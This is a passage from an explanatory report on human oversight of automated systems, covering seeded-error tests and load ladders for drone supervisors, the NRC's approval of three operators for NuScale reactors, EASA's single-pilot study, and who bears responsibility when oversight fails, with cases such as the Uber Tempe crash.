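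The test should use ordinary supervisors with ordinary training, at the hours the requirement specifies, because engineers who built the system know where it fails and volunteers try harder than someone in the seventh hour of a shift. The setting also matters. The National Academies describe an AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand.

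### Why seeded errors should be rare

The easiest way to reach 299 errors is to put one in every few requests, but this would change how the supervisors behave. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls. A T was present in 10 per cent of the ordinary trials. The researchers added 50 trials with feedback. Half of these contained a T for one group of students, and all of them did for the other. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, with hardly any extra false alarms.

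Further experiments suggested that the extra trials made targets seem more common and helped mainly with targets that looked like the seeded ones. A test with many staged children could therefore overstate how many children supervisors notice in service. Using many parked lorries instead could train supervisors to look for lorries.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found a different effect. They added trials to raise the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 per cent, and compared this with having two people read each image. With imitation tumours, people in the trials with more targets found more of them but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell images with targets from those without was about the same. The two studies differ on whether frequent targets make people better at detecting them or only more willing to report them. Either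 effect would inflate the hit rate in a test.

People who have seen frequent errors can remain better at catching them after errors become rare. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes airport officers who still did better after threats had become rare again. Chen and Howe estimate that such effects last a few dozen trials, or about an hour for a supervisor answering 40 requests an hour. Testers should therefore not hold a training session full of errors just before a test.

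A realistic test takes a long time, though. The company's requirement covers the last two hours of a shift, when a supervisor with twenty drones answers about 80 requests. At the natural rate of one dangerous landing in 240 requests, the testers could insert one every three shifts and would need 897 shifts to insert 299. At one an hour, they would need only 150 shifts, but dangerous landings would be at least six times as common as in service. A reasonable compromise is to run most of the test at the higher rate and a smaller part at a lower one. If the hit rate is noticeably lower in the smaller part, the company knows that its main result overstates how often supervisors catch dangerous landings in service.

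### Raising the supervision ratio step by step

A test at twenty drones could show that the plan fails, but not how many drones would be acceptable. Testers can find that number with a load ladder, which raises the supervision ratio in steps until supervisors no longer correct enough errors.

The company might try 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 drones, seeding 124 errors at each step and allowing no more than two misses per step. Each step should include a gust front as well as calm hours, and the testers should keep the mix of requests the same so that only the load changes. They should also start different supervisors at different steps, because the practice people get by always climbing from 12 to 20 could hide a decline. The company should then run the full test, with 299 new errors, on the highest step that passes, because that step might have passed by luck.

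At one seeded error an hour, all this would take about 460 supervisor shifts. Moving from twelve supervisors on duty to six would save six shifts a day, so the company would recover that time in under three months.

Before each step, the company also has to check what else changes with size. The Australian Army is preparing to combine air and land robots, including swarms, with human teams, and *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article in its journal, proposes five guidelines for doing so:

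- Agency: decide whether a swarm is one collective agent or many independent ones.
- Goals: define local and overall goals, and a way to monitor whether the team achieves them.
- Information: identify what is critical to safety, and how to assure it in the time available.
- Communication: determine who has to communicate with whom, and how to coordinate it.
- Interdependence: map who relies on whom, and watch the critical points.

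The article's most useful advice for a test is that goals should be specific, measurable and have a time limit, so that anyone can tell whether the team has met them. If one robot reports after 10 minutes and another after 30, the combined picture may be too old to use. The article also identifies three difficulties that increase as the team grows: judging what risk is acceptable, people deciding more slowly than machines, and keeping communication in order.

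The guideline on agency shows that the supervision ratio depends on what counts as one agent. If a commander treats a swarm of forty drones as a single agent, the ratio is one to one, even though forty drones can still go wrong. A load ladder for swarms should therefore count decisions per hour as well as machines.

The framework sets out stages of preparation but gives no load levels, thresholds or tests. It adapts an earlier set of principles, replacing "ethics" with "information" and "trust" with "interdependence" because the article is about technical safety. An army could follow all five guidelines without learning whether its commanders notice a wrongly identified target. The load ladder would measure this, once someone has decided which errors matter.

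### Human readiness levels

Engineers have long rated a technology's maturity on a nine-level scale. Human readiness levels do the same for how ready a system is for its users. The American National Standards Institute approved a standard for these levels in September 2021 (Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, 2022). *Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) describes the levels and reports that the US Defense Department is adopting the standard.

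| Levels | Phase | What the developers must show by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Basic research and development | Requirements based on what people can do and need |
| 4–6 | Technology demonstrations | A mature design that works in a realistic simulation or the actual environment |
| 7–9 | Full-scale testing, production and deployment | Tests with representative users, then successful operation with systematic monitoring |

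Running the company's load ladder in a simulator would support a claim to level 6. Level 7 requires tests in the real control room with the actual equipment and representative users, and level 8 requires approval in real operations. Level 9 requires successful use "across the operational envelope", meaning the full range of conditions for which the system is intended. If the company has flown only ten drones per supervisor, it may have reached level 9 for ten, but that rating would be hard to justify for twenty.

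Yalim and Handley propose that an AI system should pass two checks at every level, one of the technology and one of how people understand and use it, so that a better accuracy score wouldn't make up for a confusing screen. However, Handley (2025) points out in *Human System Integration Framework (HSIF) Activities to Support Human Readiness Levels (HRLs)* that the standard doesn't specify how to produce the data behind a rating, so two companies could both claim level 7 even if one had tested with 299 seeded errors and the other had held an informal afternoon session with six users.

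### When to test again

In 2022, the National Academies found that the US Defense Department's approach to testing did not suit systems that include AI. The department tested a technology during development and then in operation, which works when the technology stays the same. But developers now update software continually, and a small change can have unexpected effects on the people who use it. The department didn't test explicitly for AI's blind spots. In one of the report's examples, a Tesla mistook the moon for a traffic light. The department also had no system for periodically checking whether a model still suited current conditions.

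The National Academies call for user tests before each software update, especially one that changes what users see or how the system behaves. They also want testing facilities that can repeat trials with people after any meaningful software change or a change in the environment, but they leave others to define "meaningful". Langer and colleagues also consider it an open question how often to test, and mention personnel changes as another possible reason to test again.

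A company can settle this for itself by listing the triggers in advance. For the drones, they might be:

| Change | Why the old result may no longer hold | New test |
|---|---|---|
| More drones or requests per supervisor | Less time for each request | The next step of the load ladder |
| New software version | Different errors, or rarer ones | A short test before release, with new kinds of error |
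| New places or tasks | Unfamiliar pictures and dangers | Seeded errors from the new setting |
| New staff, longer shifts or fewer colleagues | Different skill, fatigue or backup | A test with the new staff or schedule |

Software improvements also call for a test, since people tend to miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. A test lasting 150 shifts would make monthly updates impossible, so the company needs a short test for most updates and the full one for changes to how drones recognise people or what supervisors see. The short test can rule out only a large decline in supervisors' judgement. Someone outside the team that wants to release the update should decide which test applies.

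### Monitoring in service

Even a good test covers only the weeks in which it runs. Checking supervisors' past decisions can continue after the test, but it reveals little about rare errors. The 120 drones send 1,920 requests a day, including about eight for dangerous landings. If supervisors miss 1 per cent of those and an auditor rechecks 5 per cent of all requests, the auditor would find a missed dangerous landing about once in 250 days.

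Seeded errors work faster. If each of the six supervisors received one per shift, a miss rate of 1 per cent would produce a miss about every 17 days, and a rate of 5 per cent would produce one about every three days. The company would also collect 299 new trials every 50 days. The software must prevent drones from acting on a seeded proposal, even if a supervisor approves it. Supervisors should know that errors are seeded, but not when. If managers cut pay for missed seeds, supervisors will have a strong reason to learn to recognise them.

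The company can get an earlier warning by tracking requests per hour, the time left when a supervisor opens each one, and the share of correct proposals that supervisors reject. It should also check a sample of landings for which the drone never sent a request, because measuring supervisors' answers can't reveal errors in those landings.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish the people who correct individual outputs in real time from those who look for patterns over weeks and can have the system redesigned. The company needs both, since a supervisor who sees one odd picture cannot know that five colleagues saw the same thing. The National Academies recommend an incident repository, where users and their managers record wrong or unexpected behaviour and someone regularly analyses the records. If three supervisors report that drones overlook people under parasols, the engineers can work on the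 software while the testers add parasols to the next set of seeded errors.

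## What happened when regulators examined plans for fewer human operators?

A company that tests its own supervisors decides whether they have passed, but in nuclear power and airline flying a regulator has to agree. Both industries have recently proposed using fewer operators. In May 2021 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted a crew of three for a plant with up to twelve small reactors. In June 2025 researchers working for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concluded that nobody could yet show that an airliner with one pilot at the controls is as safe as one with two.

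### Twelve reactors and one control room

NuScale Power is a US company that designs small reactors, up to twelve of which would share a control room. US staffing rules were written for plants with one or two large reactors, and their staffing table stops at two reactors per control room. A separate clause requires a licensed operator at the controls for each fuelled reactor. A full NuScale plant would therefore need up to twelve operators, but in 2015 the company proposed six.

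A plant owner who wants fewer operators than the rules require needs an exemption. The NRC then considers whether the public would be about as safe as under the existing rules. *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process*, a blog post by the Breakthrough Institute, an advocacy group, argues that the staffing rules rest on assumptions about large reactors, and that companies should be free to show how each design meets the safety objectives without requesting an exemption. This is a fair criticism of the number twelve, which has little to do with the work at a NuScale plant. Still, the procedure makes the applicant explain what will replace the missing people.

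The NRC reviews much more than the number of operators. *Human Factors Engineering*, its 2020 evaluation of the twelve-reactor design, follows a process with twelve elements. The company studies experience at other plants, decides what to automate, breaks the operators' work into tasks and uses those tasks to set the crew size. It also identifies the human actions that matter most for safety. It then designs displays, procedures and training around the tasks, and tests the whole control room with trained crews. After construction, the plant's owner checks that the finished control room matches the tested one, and monitors operators' performance for as long as the plant runs. Unlike the EU AI Act, this process includes a test with users at the proposed staffing level.

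### From six operators to three

NuScale tested its six-person crew in August 2016. Two crews each worked through three scenarios in a control room simulator, and NRC staff watched one of the two weeks of trials. In one event, a single reactor's power rose, and the operators noticed within seconds of the change appearing on their displays. The NRC accepted the six-person crew size.

The results were good enough for NuScale to try a crew of three in May 2019. One senior operator is both shift manager and control room supervisor, and the other two work the controls. One of those two must also hold a senior licence, so that a senior operator stays in the room if the supervisor leaves. The crew supervises twelve reactors, or four per operator.

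NuScale Power (2021) describes the trials in its staffing plan, which it published with the NRC's evaluation. The designers wanted scenarios as demanding as any a crew might face. They chose three themes: emergencies in which operators must add water to a reactor, events that affect several reactors, and failures of automation. Software picked tasks at random from a list of high-workload tasks, and the designers built the scenarios around them. They aimed to cover 70 per cent of the operating conditions listed in the NRC's guidance. They did not reuse the 2016 scenarios, because the participants might have read about them.

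One scenario led to core damage whatever the crew did. Another combined a serious event at one reactor with further problems at a second. In the last, a single event affected every reactor, and the crew had to shut them all down by hand.

Two crews of three ran each scenario once, for six runs in all. The participants had already taken part in the full test of the control room, after 260 hours of classroom teaching and 120 hours in the simulator. They practiced in the simulator for another 30 hours before the new trials. NuScale told the NRC that it had chosen them for their availability and location, without considering their earlier performance. Only three of the 20 events in the scenarios had come up during practice.

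For these trials, NuScale added an observer who was not responsible for the control room's design. NRC staff later watched recordings of every run.

At set points, the operators rated their workload on NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire scored here from 0 to 100, and answered questions about the state of the plant.

| Role | Average workload | Range of averages |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor and shift manager | 18 | 11–25 |
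| Reactor operator 1 | 21 | 15–28 |
| Reactor operator 2 | 13 | 10–15 |

A supervisor gave the highest single score, 80 for frustration, in the scenario that the crew could not win. Scores for situation awareness ranged from 90 to 100 per cent and averaged 97. The crews met every time limit with time to spare. Over the six runs, they left one task unfinished, an administrative task with no deadline. Both crews had put it aside to deal with a reactor fault, and one never got back to it.

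In a rehearsal before these trials, the three-person crews worked through the 2016 scenarios. They completed all the timed tasks on time. Their reported workloads were similar to those of the six-person crews, and their average score for situation awareness was the same, 93 per cent. This is the closest NuScale came to comparing the two crew sizes directly. The company had not kept the old scenarios secure, although the NRC thought it unlikely that the participants had seen them.

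The results are encouraging, but the trial was very small. By the formula for seeded errors, six runs without a failure would rule out only failure rates above 39 per cent, even if each run had used a different crew. The scenarios included automation failures, but the published results do not give the share that the crews caught.

The trials were also easier in one respect than working under the staffing plan, because all three operators were in the room when each scenario began. The plan lets one of them be elsewhere on the site. When the NRC asked about this, NuScale replied that the plant's design gives the absent operator ample time to return. The NRC agreed that the remaining two could cope.

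### Why the NRC accepted three

The NRC approved the plan on 26 May 2021, mainly because the reactors need little from their operators. It attached conditions that keep the demands on operators low.

The most important condition is that the safety analysis must not rely on any operator action during design-basis accidents, the accidents that a plant's designers must plan for. The reactor therefore has to stay safe even if everyone in the control room does nothing. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *NuScale Topical Report* (2021), a letter from the independent experts who advise the NRC, operators would not need to intervene for 72 hours.

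The response to rarer accidents, in which several safety systems fail together, may depend on people, but only through two "important human actions". Each must be easy to recognise, and one operator must be able to perform it from the control room. In the design NuScale tested, these actions add water to the reactor vessel or the containment around it. Operators have about 90 minutes to act in the most urgent case the company analysed.

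Other conditions protect the control room's design. The displays must continuously show whether each reactor's vital safety functions are intact, and link directly to the right procedure when one is not. Operators must also be trained in subjects such as reactor physics and limiting damage to the core.

The approval also assumes that other people do some of the work. A separate team directs refuelling, another employee handles calls to outside agencies in an emergency, and the three operators do not serve as the plant's fire brigade. The figure of three operators leaves out several colleagues, as did the figure of one commander for the drone swarm.

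An owner whose plant departs from any of these conditions has to evaluate the effect on the crew before using the staffing plan. This mattered in 2021 because NuScale was already planning to raise each reactor's output from 50 to 60 megawatts, and the NRC did not know whether a more powerful reactor would require more of its operators. The NRC decided that the conditions were enough protection, because if the extra power made an operator action necessary in a design-basis accident, the plant would no longer qualify for a crew of three without further evidence.

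The conditions protect better against operators doing too little than against operators doing the wrong thing. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling water. The NRC responded by putting an engineer in every control room, and NuScale later proposed removing that engineer.

### Removing the shift technical advisor

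From January 1980, every US nuclear plant had to have a shift technical advisor on duty. The advisor has an engineering degree or the equivalent, and helps the shift supervisor work out what is happening when something goes wrong. Since 1985, plants have been able to give this role to a qualified senior operator. NuScale's crew of six included an advisor, but its crew of three does not.

To justify the change, NuScale reviewed the 32 tasks it had originally given the advisor. It split some and deleted others, which left 27. Seventeen were oversight tasks that the control room supervisor was already responsible for, eight concerned the emergency plan, and two were routine notifications that could wait. NuScale reassigned all 27 to the remaining crew, and NRC staff saw the crew perform reassigned tasks in the recordings.

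The NRC asked whether it mattered that nobody on the shift would need a technical degree. NuScale said this would have no impact because operators' training now includes the relevant engineering. The NRC did not consider better training enough on its own. It agreed to remove the advisor because the crew would also have clearer displays, a simpler plant and enough time to telephone an engineer. It added that the second senior operator could give the supervisor an independent assessment.

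That last argument is the weakest, because the second senior operator is working the controls and may share the supervisor's misunderstanding of events, whereas an advisor can stand back. Having time to call for help is a better substitute for an advisor, provided that the crew realises it needs help.

*Elimination of the Shift Technical Advisor for the NuScale Design* (2021), a paper by NRC staff for the agency's commissioners, calls the approach the first of its kind and notes that it has policy implications.

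The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards found three operators adequate, and no member opposed the plan outright, but it called the decision a "major departure" from decades of practice that could set a strong precedent. It recommended that an independent engineer join the crew when the first plant starts up and stay until the operators have experience running several reactors. The committee also warned that operators could become over-confident in the computer interface, and wanted them to practise with confusing partial failures as well as complete ones. This is sensible because operators would notice a blank screen much more easily than a plausible wrong number.

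Committee member Dennis Bley came closest to dissenting. In *Perspective on an Independent Shift Technical Advisor*, he accepts the removal but calls this "narrow agreement" that applies only to the systems and practices planned for NuScale. The NRC (2021) told the committee in June that it would check how each future applicant meets the conditions. That should make it harder for the owner of a more demanding reactor to cite NuScale as a precedent.

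### A smaller plant and the risk of too little work

NuScale has since designed a smaller plant, the US460, with up to six reactors. It would still have three operators, so the supervision ratio falls from four reactors per operator to two. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* chapter on the US460 accepts the earlier trials as evidence for this crew, since operators who coped with twelve reactors should have less work with six. The new design has no important human actions.

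The NRC had reasoned that a crew that manages the hardest conditions will also manage easier ones. In the chapter on the US460, it acknowledges an exception when operators have too little to do, because they may turn to paperwork and be slow to notice that something has changed.

The NRC gives three reasons why the plant would still be safe: one operator's main job is to monitor the reactors, alarms signal changes, and operators have a relatively long time to take any necessary action. The first reason is doubtful, given Bainbridge's warning about watching uneventful displays. The other two are more convincing. The 2019 trials are not evidence about underload, because NuScale designed them to be busy. A test of underload would need a long, dull shift with one subtle fault near the end.

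The US460's complete control room also has not yet passed its own test. Under the NRC's evaluation, the plant's owner must show before operation that crews met the criteria in every scenario, after NuScale has corrected the causes of any failures. Owners of either plant would need an exemption to run it with three operators. The NRC's certification rule sets the minimum at six for the twelve-reactor design.

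### An independent study with six reactors

NuScale designed the plant, trained the crews and ran the trials, so independent results would be valuable. In *Staffing in small modular reactors*, Arigi and Eitrheim studied two staffing arrangements with licensed nuclear operators in a simulator of a six-reactor plant. They did not give the operators a defined concept of operation, which would have specified who does what. They examined the operators' workload and how they divided responsibility, monitored the reactors and set priorities when one or more reactors failed.

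The study is a limited check on NuScale's results. NuScale's crews had fixed roles and hundreds of hours of training in them, so the two sets of operators were doing different jobs. Whether people without set roles did well or badly, their performance would not show whether three trained operators are enough. Arigi and Eitrheim present their findings as first impressions and regard staffing policy for small reactors as an open question. They think the answer may depend on how crews communicate, how much of the plant is automatic and how the control room is designed. A stronger check would be for an outside laboratory to run NuScale's scenarios with crews of three and six that the company had not selected.

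### One pilot in the cockpit

Aircraft manufacturers approached EASA with two ideas. In extended minimum-crew operations, the more modest idea, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, so that long-haul flights need fewer pilots. In single-pilot operations, one person would fly the whole way. EU rules require two pilots on large airliners, and EASA wanted to know whether either idea could be equally safe.

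The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a study led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) brings together the study's findings on the cruise phase. The researchers set out what two pilots do in normal flight and in situations such as a fuel leak, a sick passenger or smoke in the cockpit, then asked what would change in each case if one pilot were asleep. They drew on earlier research, interviews with industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

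One pilot would be alone for much longer than pilots are used to. Pilots are already allowed to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. In the experiments, the resting pilot was away for 150 minutes, including the time to wake up and catch up.

The experiment in an Airbus A320 simulator examined fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. The pilots who flew alone found the workload comfortable but were bored. In 80 per cent of crews, they reported high fatigue, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. When the rest period ended early, crews found it hard to work as a team again. They still handled an engine fire as well as crews who had been together throughout. The researchers treat this result cautiously because the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began.

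In an Airbus A350 simulator, pilots faced both normal flights and failures. A complicated system failure sometimes gave the lone pilot a high workload, though this varied a lot between crews. When a passenger fell ill, pilots who called their colleague back early had an easier time than those who waited. One pilot chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected this only after the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together.

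### What the second pilot does

The wrong-airport case is an example of what can go wrong when nobody cross-checks an airliner's pilot. Software could check some predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found no technology or procedure that could replace another pilot's check in every situation. Pilots can check their own work, but one who has misunderstood a situation will probably misunderstand it again.

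The second pilot also notices if the first becomes incapacitated, which can mean anything from a heart attack to confusion or extreme tiredness. In a 1971 experiment that simulated subtle incapacitation, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice. Rutten and colleagues found no device that could match a second pilot at detecting all kinds of incapacitation. Cameras may have trouble with sunglasses and changing light, and pilots are unlikely to accept sensors attached to their bodies. Software could watch for odd inputs, but a pilot may have no reason to touch anything for a long time during cruise. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but that may be too late, and cargo flights have no flight attendants.

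Waking the other pilot does not immediately solve the problem, because sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes. Earlier research found that it affected performance, but the A320 experiment did not. A fixed waiting period after waking would be hard to enforce in an emergency, and most participants in the A350 simulator had difficulty keeping to one. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people may have only 15 seconds in which they can still act. In that time, the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the danger and put on an oxygen mask.

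The pilot flying would also have to stay strapped in for the whole period, but healthy pilots use the toilet about every two hours.

The problems are greater if no second pilot is on board. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, cite US accident data from 1980 to 1989. Pilots on scheduled airline flights became incapacitated 51 times, and each time the other pilot recovered the aircraft safely. On charter and similar flights there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. The report's own survey suggests that milder problems are far more common. Pilots who answered its questions on subtle incapacitation reported noticing it in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, although the survey did not define the term and the figure probably includes tiredness.

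Some small jets already fly commercially with one pilot, and defenders of single-pilot flying can cite them in its favor. Rutten and colleagues reply that regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because an accident kills fewer people.

During take-off and landing, a system would have to detect a pilot's incapacitation almost instantly and fly the aircraft itself. An airliner that can do this hardly needs a pilot for routine flying, so the pilot would mostly monitor it and wait for a decision the software could not make, which is Bainbridge's irony again. An assistant on the ground could help, but one who watched several flights would face long periods of boredom and sudden bursts of work, and would depend on a secure radio link. If each flight had its own assistant, the airline would not save any staff.

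### The conclusion of June 2025

Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated" for flying with one pilot during cruise. The companion report found that significant issues must still be solved before flying the whole way with one pilot could be equally safe.

This does not prove that the plans are dangerous. The researchers could not judge how well the new cockpit systems for supporting a lone pilot would work, because the manufacturers had not given them the details. One of the experiments also had few participants. A manufacturer could reasonably say that the researchers had assessed today's cockpit instead of the planned one, but it could have supplied the missing details.

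The study also found few benefits to offset the risk. Assuming that the EU would keep its limits on pilots' working hours, the researchers did not expect airlines to save money. Airlines would also have to pay for new equipment and training.

EASA accepted the conclusion. Its European Plan for Aviation Safety for 2025 now concentrates on developing new cockpit technology for use with two pilots, such as a "smart cockpit" that might monitor pilots' alertness and reduce their workload. The agency would consider flying with fewer people only after airlines had gathered data on whether the technology makes ordinary flights safer. While they gather that data, the second pilot would still be there in case the system misses something.

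### Why the decisions differed

| | Three operators for twelve reactors | One pilot in the cruise |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Safety comparable to the existing rules, tested against time limits for tasks | Two pilots in the cockpit |
| Who supplied the evidence | The company, with audits by the NRC | Publicly funded researchers, without details of the manufacturers' new systems |
| Time for a human to act | 72 hours in design-basis accidents, about 90 minutes in the most urgent rarer one | As little as 15 seconds |
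| Trials | Six runs by two crews | Two simulator experiments, one with few participants |

Both regulators wanted the smaller crew to be about as safe as the existing one, but they applied this standard differently. NuScale never tested its three operators against a crew of twelve. Its crews had to finish their tasks in time, with an acceptable workload and a good grasp of events. The researchers in Europe looked for something that would do each of the second pilot's jobs equally well. The lone pilots in the A320 simulator might have looked fairly successful if they had been judged only by tasks and workload. NuScale would have had more trouble if the NRC had insisted on a full replacement for the independent engineer.

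In both cases, the burden of proof lay with those who wanted fewer people, so gaps in the evidence favoured keeping the existing crew. NuScale filled enough of these gaps by building a simulator, running trials and answering the NRC's questions, but the aircraft manufacturers did not fill theirs.

The time available to respond explains much more about why one plan succeeded than the number of trials does. Neither set of trials was large enough to estimate how often a crew would fail in a rare emergency. A reactor that can stay safe without intervention for 72 hours after an accident has an extremely long neglect time, in the terms of the fan-out formula. NuScale's six runs had to show only that three people could manage a few simple actions without hurrying. Six flights could not provide similar reassurance about a pilot who may have seconds to react.

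The drone company can use the same distinction. Its original drones depend on a prompt human response, as an airliner does, while drones with the lock on descent are closer to NuScale's reactors. Like NuScale's conditions, the lock handles a missing human response better than a wrong one.

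## Who is responsible when oversight fails, and when does adding a person not help?

Suppose a drone supervisor wrongly approves a landing near the end of a shift, and the drone injures a child. The lock on descent did not prevent the injury, because the supervisor's approval released it. Anyone looking for a culprit will find the supervisor first, because the company's log includes the supervisor's name and the time of the click. The log may not include how many other requests were waiting or when a manager halved the number of supervisors.

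In other accidents, nobody seems to deserve the blame, or so many people contributed that nobody is held responsible. All of these problems get worse as a system grows.

### When nobody could have known

People have traditionally held a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that this breaks down with machines that learn, because their makers and operators cannot, even in principle, predict how the machines will behave. Society must then either stop using such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or face cases where no one can be held responsible. The drone company would have this problem if its software learned from thousands of approved landings that parasols mark good landing spots, which nobody had taught it or could have predicted.

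In *Responsibility gaps*, Da Silva (2024) describes a responsibility gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories can assign and how much people strongly feel someone should bear. This suggests that we could close the gap by either assigning more responsibility or revising the feeling.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) considers assigning more responsibility because the AI is a mechanism people chose for their activity. This is a convincing reason to require compensation. The company could not foresee the parasol error, but it could foresee that learning software would make some unexpected errors, and it flew over gardens anyway. The argument is weaker as a reason to punish an individual engineer. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2024) attributes the problem to how people think about responsibility rather than to any advanced technology.

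The gap widens as a fleet grows, because the fleet encounters more situations that nobody has studied and its machines affect each other in more ways. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) proves that accountability is impossible in groups of people and AI agents that meet certain formal conditions. Designers would still have to work out whether their system meets those conditions.

### When many people had a part

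Often many people could have prevented the harm, but each controlled only part of the system. This is the problem of many hands, which Helen Nissenbaum applied to computing in the 1990s. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician entered certain commands too quickly, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error indicating that it had not, so the technician delivered another. Several programmers and executives had shaped the machine, so it was hard to single out anyone to blame.

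Machine learning increases the number of people whose work can contribute to a failure. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) points to the many stages of building a model, from design and training to monitoring, and to general-purpose toolkits that developers use for narrow tasks the toolkits' makers did not have in mind. AI agents also take instructions from more sources. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that an agent may act on a system prompt, a user's request, its own generated text, sensor data and messages from other agents, and these can come from different people.

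If the drone company joined its control room to those of two other cities, a third company's software could move a landing request down the queue before a supervisor in one city approved the landing in another. If the landing went wrong, everyone involved could truthfully blame someone else.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a problem that can follow from the other two. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

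Elish's examples include the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, as she walked her bicycle across a road at night. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that Vasquez had been streaming a video on her phone for the whole trip and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash.

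The NTSB also found that the car's software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, and it could not predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk. The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay to avoid false alarms and give the driver time to take over. The company had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other.

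Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the drivers, but their managers rarely watched the recordings.

The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor management of safety as a contributing factor. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, emphasized the company's role more, calling the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*, 2019). Prosecutors said in 2019 that they saw no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide (ABC15, *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty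 to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023).

Vasquez could probably have prevented the death, so hers is not a pure case of a moral crumple zone. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to watch a machine less closely when it seldom fails. Uber could have expected some of its drivers to stop watching, and it removed the colleague who might have noticed. Vasquez deserved some blame, but the managers who set up her job also deserved a good deal of it.

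Blame can also shift back to companies, though slowly. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. All 228 people on board died. Much of the news coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them on other aircraft. A French court acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023, finding some errors but "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026, an appeals court found both companies guilty of manslaughter and "solely and entirely responsible", according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal. "Solely" seems too strong, since investigators had found that the crew's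 responses contributed, but the judgment shows how differently courts can assign blame on the same facts.

### Requirements for sharing responsibility

Giving each supervisor more machines makes a moral crumple zone more likely. Suppose a drone supervisor catches 95 per cent of wrong proposals and misses about one every five shifts with ten drones. With twenty drones, the supervisor misses about one every two and a half shifts, and so is held responsible for twice as many mistakes despite being just as careful as before.

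The company could write requirements to prevent this:

| Requirement | For the drones | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Named authority | The log names the manager who set the supervision ratio as well as the supervisor who approved the landing | Pick past landings at random and ask who could have changed each condition |
| A record of what the supervisor saw | The log stores the picture, the proposal, the time left and the number of requests waiting | Replay a sample of decisions |
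| A right to stop without penalty | Any supervisor may ground their drones or refuse to take more | Audit pay and appraisals after real stops |
| Duties on designers and managers | Designers disclose known blind spots, and managers stay within the last ratio that passed a test | Compare staff rosters with test results |

Naming an authority can backfire if the company names only the supervisor. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation. Elish points out that this has not changed in decades, although software now does much of the flying. A named person should therefore have powers that match that responsibility. *Formalising human-in-the-loop*, a paper on the legal and moral responsibility of overseers, distinguishes people who only monitor a system, people who take one action at the end and people who interact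 with it throughout. It argues that the safety and legal status of these arrangements differ greatly, so it would be unfair to hold everyone "in the loop" to the same standard.

Records can also be one-sided. After the Tempe crash, television stations repeatedly showed footage of Vasquez looking down, but no camera had filmed the meeting where managers decided to remove the second operator. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes auditing systems of several AI agents to reconstruct which recorded actions caused a particular harm. Such a reconstruction can only be as fair as the record, which is a reason to record staffing and design decisions too.

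Uber's changes after the crash are a useful model for the other two requirements. Uber put two people back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and moved its safety team out of the department that ran the tests. Any employee could report a concern and request a halt, which is weaker than a right to stop because a manager can still refuse.

### Ben Green's case against relying on overseers

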